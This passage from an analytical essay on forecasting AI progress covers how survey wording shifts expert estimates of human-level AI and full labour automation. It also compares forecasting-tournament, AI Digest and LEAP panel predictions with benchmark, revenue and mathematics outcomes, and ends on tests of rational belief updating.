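| What Mei believes if her true date is 34 years away | 7% | 26% | 58% | 34 years |
| What she believes if her true date is 17 years away | 26% | 58% | 85% | 17 years |
| What she then reports, with the odds cut by four | 8% | 26% | 59% | 34 years |

A factor of four is large compared with the effect that Redelmeier and colleagues found, where a longer list of diagnoses cut the odds doctors gave gastroenteritis by a factor of about 2.4. Still, the answers alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. Each respondent saw only one wording, and HLMI has not arrived, so nobody can check either group's accuracy. In the preprint of their paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) write that they do not know which wording is more accurate. They also used both wordings for 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry. Outcomes on those tasks could show which wording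 works better over short periods, though it might not be the better one for HLMI.

Changing the wording made less difference to answers about human extinction. The team asked one group for the chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 47% gave at least 10%. Another group estimated the chance that this happens because people cannot control advanced AI, which is only one of the ways it could happen, yet 51% gave at least 10%. This resembles the conjunction fallacy, but the four-point gap between groups of 1,321 and 661 people could easily be chance. A third group considered only the next hundred years, and 41% gave at least 10%, a lower share, as expected for a shorter period.

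Answers are not always stable when the question changes. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Those who first saw examples of very unlikely events gave far lower estimates, and the answers to different versions of the question differed by a factor of nearly a million.

### Every task or every occupation

The 2023 dates were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, a gap of 69 years. Portfolio reports dates of 2042 and 2098 for the December 2024 survey, which reduces the gap to 56 years.

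If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, full automation of labour (FAOL) should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), yet respondents expected it later. The 2023 answers were much closer at the early end, with 10% dates of 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL, and differed mainly over how long the remaining work might take.

The two questions differed in several ways, and random assignment cannot show which difference mattered.

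One possible explanation is how respondents interpreted the definitions. They may think of physical work, such as surgery, when they read "occupation" and of computer work when they read "task". They may also date FAOL by when employers will have replaced their workers, although both definitions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues, reviewing the survey for a report on forecasting methods, describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If specialists in forecasting read it that way, some respondents probably did too, and a later date would be reasonable for them because adoption can lag behind feasibility.

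Another candidate is an instruction that only the HLMI group received, to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". People asked about FAOL were free to allow for wars, bans and economic collapse. How likely would they have to think these were? Suppose the HLMI curve reaches 85% by 2116, and that FAOL would follow the same curve unless a disruption stopped progress for good. The chance of such a disruption, *d*, would have to satisfy

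(1 − *d*) × 85% = 50%

which makes *d* about 41%. That is a gloomy view of the next century, so the instruction probably explains part of the gap at most.

The order of the questions may matter more. Before giving a date for FAOL, people estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated and estimated a date for it. They had therefore already considered a hard case and given it a late date when they reached the FAOL question. The survey did not ask the HLMI group to name the hardest task. Support theory would predict a later FAOL date after people had considered these obstacles, and so would anchoring on the date for the last occupation. Neither explanation makes the later date a worse forecast, since thinking of the hardest job is a sensible way to estimate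 when machines can do all of them.

The HLMI date seems too early to fit the researchers' other answers. They gave later even-chance dates for machines replacing surgeons and AI researchers than for machines doing every task. They also expected AI to need 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics (a forecast that now looks far too slow), but only 24 to reach HLMI. The last two forecasts are compatible, because a machine could outdo every human mathematician without solving a problem that defeats them all. It is harder to see how machines could do every task but not yet replace an AI researcher. People apparently judge "every task" more loosely than they judge a particular job.

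Grace and colleagues also used a third method, asking respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. An area that had covered a quarter of the distance in five years would need another fifteen at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This method assumes steady progress, though 60% of respondents said progress in their area had sped up. It also describes a typical area of research, whereas HLMI requires machines to be better than humans at everything, so HLMI should come later than the projection.

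Grace's team could settle much of this with an experiment that asked some people the FAOL question without the list of jobs, asked others the HLMI question after a list of hard tasks, and told everyone to assume no major disruption. If the gap between the two forecasts nearly closed, the order and instructions would explain it. If the gap remained, researchers must take "occupation" to mean something different from "task".

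Adamczewski thought readers needed a single figure in the meantime. He noted that people quote the HLMI date far more often than the FAOL date, which makes researchers sound more confident of early arrival than their answers as a whole justify. He therefore combined the answers to both questions, and found that the median expert gives a 20% chance that machines can do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and 80% by 2103.

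Pooling the two questions accounts for much of the difference from the usual headline figure. In the original analysis, the chance of HLMI by 2047 is 50%, and the chance of FAOL by then is between 10% and 50%. Averaging them with equal weight gives a figure between 30% and 50%, even if individual responses are combined as before. Pooling makes good sense if the gap is a framing effect, because both questions are then noisy measures of the same belief. If respondents took the questions to be about different events, the combined figure doesn't estimate the date of either one.

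### A share mistaken for a probability

Misreporting a survey question can mislead readers even when the question was carefully worded. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a series of monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other specialists and the public. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and develops cures for cancer. *Introducing LEAP*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

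The experts forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the progress that had occurred. The 23% is therefore the share of the panel that the average expert expects to pick the rapid scenario, not the chance of that scenario. The institute corrected its wording after a reader pointed this out.

Two experts can both answer 23% while holding different beliefs. One is certain that progress will be fairly fast and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. The other thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. The first expert sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid", while the second sees a 23% chance. An average answer of 23% is compatible with any chance of such a majority from zero to almost 46%.

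A scenario can also be the "best matching" one without coming true in full. The panel could judge the rapid scenario the closest of the three even if AI had transformed software and research but cured no cancers. The probability that everything in the description happens could therefore be well below the probability that most experts choose it. The mistake was in the reporting and is not evidence that the experts' forecasts were biased, though anyone who compared the published 23% with another group's probability of rapid progress might have inferred bias.

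### Ranges that cannot all be right

Before an outcome is known, researchers can check the effect of wording and also whether people's ranges are compatible with one another. Suppose four people give 90% ranges of 20 to 40, 30 to 50, 60 to 80 and 70 to 95 for next year's best score on some benchmark. No score falls inside more than two of these ranges, so at least two people must be wrong.

Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who works on AI security, collected 90% ranges for questions about the future of AI. On one question, the ranges overlapped so little that at most half of the respondents could be right, probably because of overprecision.

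However, well-calibrated people who rely on the same evidence will sometimes all be wrong on the same question. If 10% of their ranges miss overall, half or more could miss on up to one question in five. A single question is therefore weak evidence, especially if someone picked it as the most striking. The same lack of overlap on most questions would be hard to explain without overprecision. The test also doesn't show which respondents are too sure.

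The Expert Survey shows a similar spread. In Adamczewski's combined analysis, a quarter of the researchers put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. These people attend the same conferences and read the same papers, so it is unlikely that both groups have good private reasons for their confidence. Grace and colleagues draw the related conclusion that such disagreement limits how many of their respondents can be close to the truth.

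Many researchers may not realise how much they disagree about when HLMI will arrive. When the team asked 671 of them how much their view on this differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot". Researchers who think most colleagues share their forecast have less reason to doubt it.

### Who answers and who becomes an expert

With a response rate of 15%, respondents could differ considerably from the people who didn't respond. Dropout is a much smaller problem, because 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* addresses both concerns. Even if the missing 5% all held extreme views on one side, the median would move only slightly. By the same worst-case reasoning, the median could be almost anything if 85% of a group never responds.

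The team therefore looked for public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

Most of these differences matter only if the people who did not respond hold different views from those who did. Citation counts were not significantly related to the dates respondents gave for HLMI, but region was. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the others. They made up about 39% of respondents whose region was known. If they responded at 84% of the average rate, their true share would be about 46%, and correcting for this would make the combined date less than a year earlier.

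People could still have decided whether to respond for reasons that public records don't show. To check for one such reason, the team asked respondents how much they had previously thought about when HLMI would arrive. Only 7.6% said "a great deal", so enthusiasts and worriers did not dominate the sample.

Staff at the leading AI companies now publish less at the six venues and so receive fewer invitations to the survey. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks they are probably under-represented in the 2024 results. The heads of these companies expect much faster progress than the median member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. If their researchers agree with them, a survey that reached more of those researchers would give earlier dates, but it would also include more people whose employers profit from the belief that powerful AI is near.

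Optimists are more likely to join the field, and no invitation method can correct for that. This would make specialists more optimistic than the public even if their training taught them nothing about the future. But specialists also see unpublished results, know which methods have stopped working and understand what a new benchmark score means. Both explanations fit the panel's finding, which Portfolio also reports, that the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of forecasts.

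If researchers moved their forecasts earlier as they gained inside knowledge, those with long careers should expect HLMI sooner than newcomers do. Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of time in the field, which fits better with people being optimistic before they enter it. But the comparison involved only about 200 people, and someone who has just finished a doctorate may know the latest methods better than a professor does.

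Researchers who had thought a lot about AI's social impact gave a median chance of 9% to extinction or a similar catastrophe, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it. Thinking more about the subject may have improved the first group's estimates, or they may have thought more about it because they were already worried.

Comparing forecasts with outcomes gives better evidence. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. AI experts had expected too little progress, but on those questions their greater optimism made them more accurate than superforecasters and the public. At least some of that optimism was therefore based on knowledge, though the same may not hold for forecasts of HLMI.

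## Forecasts of AI capabilities compared with outcomes

The AI experts in Todd's comparison may have done better because they knew more, but anyone who habitually expects fast progress will look skilled when progress is fast. Scoring the same kinds of forecasters on a subject where progress was slow is one way to distinguish between these explanations.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

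The Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament in 2022 with 169 participants, who were either superforecasters or experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics. They had incentives to forecast accurately and argue persuasively. They answered 172 questions, and by mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of them.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities the two groups gave to four results in AI. Three were scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems for school students), MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

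| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat each result as a yes-or-no question, the experts' probabilities have a Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters' have a score of 0.82. Answering 50% to everything would have scored better, at 0.25. The comparison is harsh because it includes only things that happened, but both groups clearly expected much slower progress than occurred.

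By contrast, superforecasters and experts overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

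In both subjects, the experts expected more change than the superforecasters. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. The experts' lead on AI could therefore come from a general tendency among experts to expect their own field to advance.

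An experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, gives better evidence of knowledge. He collected forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. According to Sarma and colleagues, experts and superforecasters both began with forecasts that were much too low. By the second year, superforecasters' forecasts were still too low, but machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, an improvement that a fixed habit of optimism would not produce.

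The tournament also compared people with two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either rule. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which favoured both rules. Taking the median of many people's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to narrowly beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

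People's scores on these questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so the scores are little help in deciding whose long-term forecasts to trust.

### When many misses count as few

Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities together gives 0.003%, or about one chance in 32,000. But the outcomes were not independent, since the same general advances in language models raised scores on all four, so this figure is not enough to establish a serious bias.

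Suppose a forecaster gives each of four outcomes a 10% chance. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all four happen is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01%. If they all depend on a single cause, such as a new training method, so that either all four happen or none do, the chance is 10%.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose the new method has a 10% chance of arriving. Each outcome has a 91% chance if it arrives and a 1% chance if it does not, so each still has a 10% chance overall:

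0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.10

The chance of all four is now

0.1 × 0.91⁴ + 0.9 × 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.069

or about 7%, which is nearly 700 times the figure for independent outcomes.

How strongly the misses count against the forecaster depends on whether the outcomes are independent. A critic might say that she should have given each of the four outcomes 50% rather than 10%. If all four happen and they are independent, the evidence favours the critic by 5⁴, or 625 to 1. If a single cause fully determines all four, the evidence favours the critic by only 5 to 1, the same as for one outcome.

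The chance that several things all happen can't exceed the chance of the least likely one. The superforecasters' answers therefore imply at most a 2.3% chance that all four AI results would occur, and the experts' at most 8.6%. Assigning 2.3% to something that then happens is still a bad miss, but forecasters who answer many unrelated questions should expect a few such misses.

Misses in different years are stronger evidence of bias than misses in a single year, because forecasters have had a chance to learn from the earlier ones. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress in both years of Steinhardt's experiment and in the 2022 tournament. They were not all the same people, but repeated misses are harder to attribute to one unexpected advance.

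### AI Digest's survey for 2025

AI Digest's 421 respondents forecast benchmark scores much more accurately than the tournament's participants had. They were forecasting only a year ahead, and many of them followed AI closely. The table gives their median forecasts, with results and figures from Epoch AI. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI can fix real software faults, OSWorld tests simple computer use, and FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems. RE-Bench consists of machine-learning tasks, on which the starting code scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1.

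| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Share of 80% ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
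| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The median forecast for revenue was about half the true figure, and the one for public concern was about three times too high.

The last column is a test of overprecision. In laboratory studies, people's 90% ranges have often contained the answer half the time or less. Here, respondents' 80% ranges contained the benchmark results 81% of the time on average, which is almost perfect calibration. However, fewer than two in five respondents gave usable ranges, and those who did may have been the more careful ones. The OSWorld figure may also be slightly wrong, since Epoch AI raised that result from 66.3% after publishing its analysis.

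The nearly exact median forecast for FrontierMath overstates how accurate forecasters were, because it combined two groups with opposite errors. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, up from a previous record of 2%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The later group probably gave this one result a little too much weight. They also started from OpenAI's own measurement, whereas Epoch AI measured o3 at closer to 19%.

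Forecasts can be wrong even when the reasoning behind them is good, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Respondents who expected high scores argued that companies trained their models specifically for this benchmark, that its tasks suited the new reasoning models, and that scores usually climb quickly once they leave the bottom of the range. Epoch AI thought all of these arguments were sound and could not fully explain why the result was lower than those respondents expected.

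Respondents also estimated the chances that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The medians have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as the 0.25 from answering 50% each time.

On weapons, many respondents argued that a model could not invent a new kind of threat. But OpenAI's definition also covered models that could help someone with basic training create a known threat. Focusing on the first possibility may have made respondents overlook the second, as support theory would predict. They also underestimated how much models would help beginners, so the oversight can explain only part of their error.

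Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, has published her own results. Her forecasts were too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she had forecast about a week before the o3 announcement. She predicted revenue of about $17 billion, little more than half the true figure. She noted that forecasters are usually criticised for the opposite, underrating benchmark progress and overrating AI's usefulness.

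### The expert panel and Todd's review

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel began in 2025, after several years in which AI benchmark scores had exceeded expectations, but its members still underestimated progress. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, has compared some of its forecasts, and his own, with the outcomes.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
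| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | Median expert: 14% in 2026. Todd: 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at an 80% success rate | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

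Todd had expected more progress than most of the panel, but his FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than the median forecast AI Digest's respondents had made for the end of 2025. Those respondents had at least six months less information than Todd. They were an unusually enthusiastic group, and their enthusiasm made their median forecast more accurate here.

The later FrontierMath scores are not fully comparable with the earlier ones. In June 2026 the benchmark's publisher corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A correct answer gets no credit if the answer key is wrong, so the corrections may have raised scores without any gain in ability. The corrections are unlikely to explain most of the rise from 40% to 94% in nine months.

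Small benchmarks also make it harder to compare forecasts with outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert on the panel expected a score of 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2030, and that GPT-5.2 reached that figure shortly after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader pointed out that the set then in use had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and the previous best models had solved one each.

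A record score is also the best of many attempts, so it partly reflects luck. Suppose ten models each have a 20% chance of solving each of 15 problems, and their results are independent. The chance that at least one model solves five or more is then 83%. Luck is a poor explanation for the 53% in Todd's review, though. If that score also came from 15 problems, the model solved eight, and the chance that at least one of the ten would solve eight or more is about 4%.

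### Forecasts about mathematics

The largest forecasting errors are in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, AI researchers gave AI an even chance of solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems by about 2054, according to Todd. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for each.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved one of the seven, the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The company had reportedly used as many as 10,000 AI agents working together (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026)). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had produced the proof with the company's model Claude. It runs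 to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check each step, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day (Hindustan Times, *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026)).

If the chance of a solution were the same every year, a forecast that gives an even chance by 2054 would imply about a 4% chance by September 2026. Todd, who had more recent evidence, estimated a 7% chance by December 2027.

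The panel's forecasts are more informative because its members explained them. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts in August and September. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less.

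Many forecasters who gave low figures pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 25 years, which implies a chance of roughly 4% a year. The Clay Institute also cannot award a prize until two years after a solution's publication, so a solution had to appear by the end of 2028 to count by 2030. At the historical rate, the chance of that was about 12%, not far below the median expert's forecast of 20%.

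The two-year rule makes the forecasts for 2027 hard to interpret. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave 2% for 2027 almost entirely because of this rule. He gave 40% for 2030. His 2% will probably score well, because no solution from 2026 can meet the rule by the end of 2027, but it does not show that he thought AI could not do the mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

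Other reasons for low forecasts concerned AI itself. Some experts wrote that a Millennium problem can take a whole career, whereas Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques. Others thought that current language models could not produce the new concepts required, or that AI needed an entirely new design. The results of 2026 contradicted these claims about what AI could do.

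Forecasters who gave high figures often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he said that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. The press later identified it as Navier-Stokes. Mayland called Hassabis's statement the biggest influence on his forecast and was surprised that others had not given it more weight. A rival company solved the problem about 20 months after the statement. Many forecasters who gave low figures never mentioned Hassabis or dismissed what company leaders said, so some of them lacked the information and others discounted it.

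Mathematicians who had made no forecasts about AI were also surprised. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told reporters he had never expected to see even the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker result that OpenAI's model proved in October, settled in his lifetime. Around the start of 2026, Cotra was about 80% sure that AI would not write a paper from scratch that was fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal by the end of the year. In May, an AI system disproved the unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim in geometry. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), one mathematician wrote that they would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation if a human had submitted it. The same mathematician bet that AI's progress in mathematics was not about to level off, which proved correct within months.

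AI's success in mathematics is still uneven. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) gives results for 49 open problems posed by FrontierMath's organisers. By autumn 2026, AI alone had solved five, and people working with AI had solved another five. These ten included one of the three problems whose solution would count as a breakthrough, but only two of the 18 in the category "solid result". A forecaster who expected AI to solve easier problems first would have misjudged both categories.

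### Forecasts that were too fast

Forecasts that overestimated progress are also easy to find. In 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* marks both as false or mostly false. Another forecaster on the list gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. OpenAI achieved this about eight months after the year ended. Someone else expected a score of 75% on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, but the best score at that point was 37.2%.

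Most of the predictions about 2025 that Taylor checked were too optimistic. She notes that this is partly a selection effect, because people who make striking near-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) has the same problem, since its anonymous compilers look for the most attention-grabbing predictions. Four of the five predictions they have settled were wrong, including Sam Altman's claim that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The correct one was that AI would win Olympiad gold, which the tournament's superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

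Todd is less critical of company leaders, whom he considers only slightly too optimistic. He thinks people would have done well to assume that anything promised within six months would take between six and 18. His assessment differs partly because of how he scores the predictions. If an executive predicts four developments within six months and they arrive after five, nine, 12 and 17 months, three of the four miss the deadline, but all arrive within the 18 months Todd allows. An executive can therefore miss many deadlines and still be right about the general direction of AI, although that doesn't help customers who hired or fired people based on the predicted dates.

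Missed deadlines are also poor evidence that the executives were overconfident. Most of the statements did not include a probability, and optimism helps companies raise money and recruit staff.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, predicted in 2016 that within five years computers would replace radiologists at reading scans. In a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (2026), he gave two reasons for the error. Cheaper scan-reading led hospitals to do more scans, so they did not need fewer radiologists. He had also based his idea of the job on one former student, who disliked dealing with people and only interpreted scans. His knowledge of neural networks could not correct this generalisation from one unrepresentative radiologist.

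### Why many forecasts were too low

Some forecasts of AI progress resemble the straight lines that people draw in experiments on exponential growth. When the panel forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, the best models had each solved one problem in 15, or about 7%. The median expert expected the score to double to 14% in 2026 but then rise only about five percentage points a year, to 33% in 2030. If scores doubled every year, they would pass 50% in 2028. However, an expert who understood exponential growth could make the same forecast if they thought the remaining problems were much harder.

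Todd admits to something like this error. He had not fully appreciated that, on a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. The revenue forecasts in the AI Digest survey fit this explanation less well, because many respondents did compound growth, but at too low a rate.

Todd's other explanation is that progress had sped up in 2024 and nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. He often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. Suppose a forecaster in early 2025 thought the time horizon might double every seven months, as it had since 2019, or every four months. Over 18 months it would grow about 6-fold on the slow trend and 23-fold on the fast one. The midpoint, measured in doublings, would be 12-fold growth.

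Her forecast would be half the true figure if the fast trend continued and twice the true figure if the slow trend returned. Hedging was reasonable if she had no evidence to favour one trend, but it becomes a bias if she keeps taking the midpoint after further results have shown which trend is right. Todd says that he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

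The outdated baseline in AI Digest's revenue question explains about 40% of that miss, if respondents would have applied the same growth to the correct figure. Outdated baselines do not always produce low forecasts. Some respondents to the SWE-bench question also started from an outdated score of 55%, although o3 had already reached about 72%, and the median forecast was still too high.

Reliance on base rates explains the Millennium forecasts better than it explains the tournament forecasts. Superforecasters in the tournament expected far more progress in hydrogen and carbon capture than occurred, so they were not simply assuming that little would change. Still, they earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, where that assumption is often wise, and this could have made them slow to accept rapid progress in AI. The mathematics forecasts relied on the record of human mathematicians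 working alone, which is a poor basis for predicting the results of a new method of finding proofs, as some forecasters correctly pointed out at the time.

The remaining explanation is genuine surprise. Few people could have foreseen the o3 result a week before OpenAI announced it, so missing it does not make a forecast biased. Surprise is a less convincing explanation for misses that continue after the news is out. By late 2025 forecasters had seen several years of benchmark scores above expectations, yet the panel's median forecasts for 2026 were still too low. Some had also read Hassabis's statement and disregarded it. They may have had sensible reasons to distrust a company's claims, but they did not lack the evidence.

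### Capabilities and their effects

Some commentators think forecasters underrate AI's capabilities and overrate its effects on society. Richard Hanania argues that people who predicted rapid improvement have been right, which makes it more puzzling that growth and job losses have not followed. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer a reason in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organisations change more slowly and will set the pace of AI's effects. Forecasters who overlook this delay will tend to make both errors.

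Hinton's prediction about radiologists and the overestimate of public concern about technology both fit this pattern. Respondents who gave the highest figures for concern had expected job losses and worries about AI safety to attract more attention than they did. Epoch AI suspects that many others picked a round number. However, as Todd points out, most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. They were right, so they didn't overrate every kind of social effect.

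Revenue is the strongest evidence against the pattern, because it depends on adoption by paying customers and almost everybody underestimated it. *AI 2027*, a scenario known for its aggressive forecasts, projected that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Only Todd's own forecast for the end of 2026, $225 billion for the leading companies combined, may prove too high.

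AI companies' revenue can grow very fast without much visible change in society. The $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July 2026 is less than 0.1% of the world's economic output. A modest number of companies that use AI heavily, especially to write software, could account for much of that revenue. Forecasters could therefore be off by half on revenue and still correctly predict that the effect on the whole economy would be too small to notice.

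The panel's question about work tasks measures adoption more directly. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

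## How forecasters revised their dates for human-level AI

Although nobody can yet score dates for human-level AI, forecasters keep changing them, and some errors are visible in the changes alone. The rule that a forecaster should not be able to predict the average direction of her own revisions has a simple formula. If *p*ₜ is the probability she gives at time *t* to an event such as human-level AI arriving before 2035, then

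*E*[*p*ₜ₊₁ | what she knows at *t*] = *p*ₜ

where *E* is the average over everything she might learn next.

### Movement and uncertainty

Two economists, Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this condition into a test that works even for an outsider who doesn't know what evidence the forecaster saw. They measure how much she changed her mind by adding up her squared revisions:

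movement = Σ (*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ)²

They measure her uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when she says 50% and zero when she is sure either way. If she updates soundly, the movement in her forecasts equals, on average, the reduction in her uncertainty.

Their example is a person who watches two tosses of a fair coin and keeps stating the chance that both will be heads.

| Tosses | Her probability of two heads | Movement |
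|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |

The four cases are equally likely, so her average movement is 0.1875. This equals her initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75, which falls to zero by the end.

Suppose a forecaster's estimated chance of human-level AI before 2035 goes from 30% to 60% and back, twice in one year. Her movement, the sum of the squared changes in her forecast, is 0.36, but she is as uncertain as when she began. She has probably been overreacting to news, although a sound forecaster could occasionally have such a year. An analyst would need to see much more movement to be confident that a single forecaster was overreacting. A sound forecaster who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 2.69, which would take about 30 moves between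 35% and 65%.

Too little movement suggests the opposite error, the conservatism that Edwards found with his poker chips. Augenblick and Rabin found too much movement among over 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement in their forecasts exceeded the reduction in uncertainty by 20%. People who revised their forecasts a lot on one event tended to do so on others. Prices in a large sports betting market passed the test after the economists removed very rapid fluctuations.

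AI forecasters rarely publish the numbers this test needs. Most give only a year, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster could produce any sequence of expected values. A five-year revision is a much larger change for someone whose range covers six years than for someone whose range covers a century, so the dates are hard to interpret without the ranges.

### Why a date recedes

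A median date should also move as time passes. Suppose human-level AI has a 3% chance of arriving each year, and a forecaster knows this. At the start of 2020, her median is about 23 years away, around 2043. If human-level AI hasn't arrived by the start of 2030, her median is still about 23 years away, around 2053, so it has become one year later for each year that passed.

She looks as though she has learned nothing, but her probabilities meet the condition. In 2020 she gave AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2043. After ten years, that chance is 100% if AI has arrived and 32% if it has not. The chance that it would arrive in those ten years was 26%, and

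26% × 100% + 74% × 32% ≈ 50%

Observers only ever see the branch in which AI has not arrived yet, so they see her date recede every time they look.

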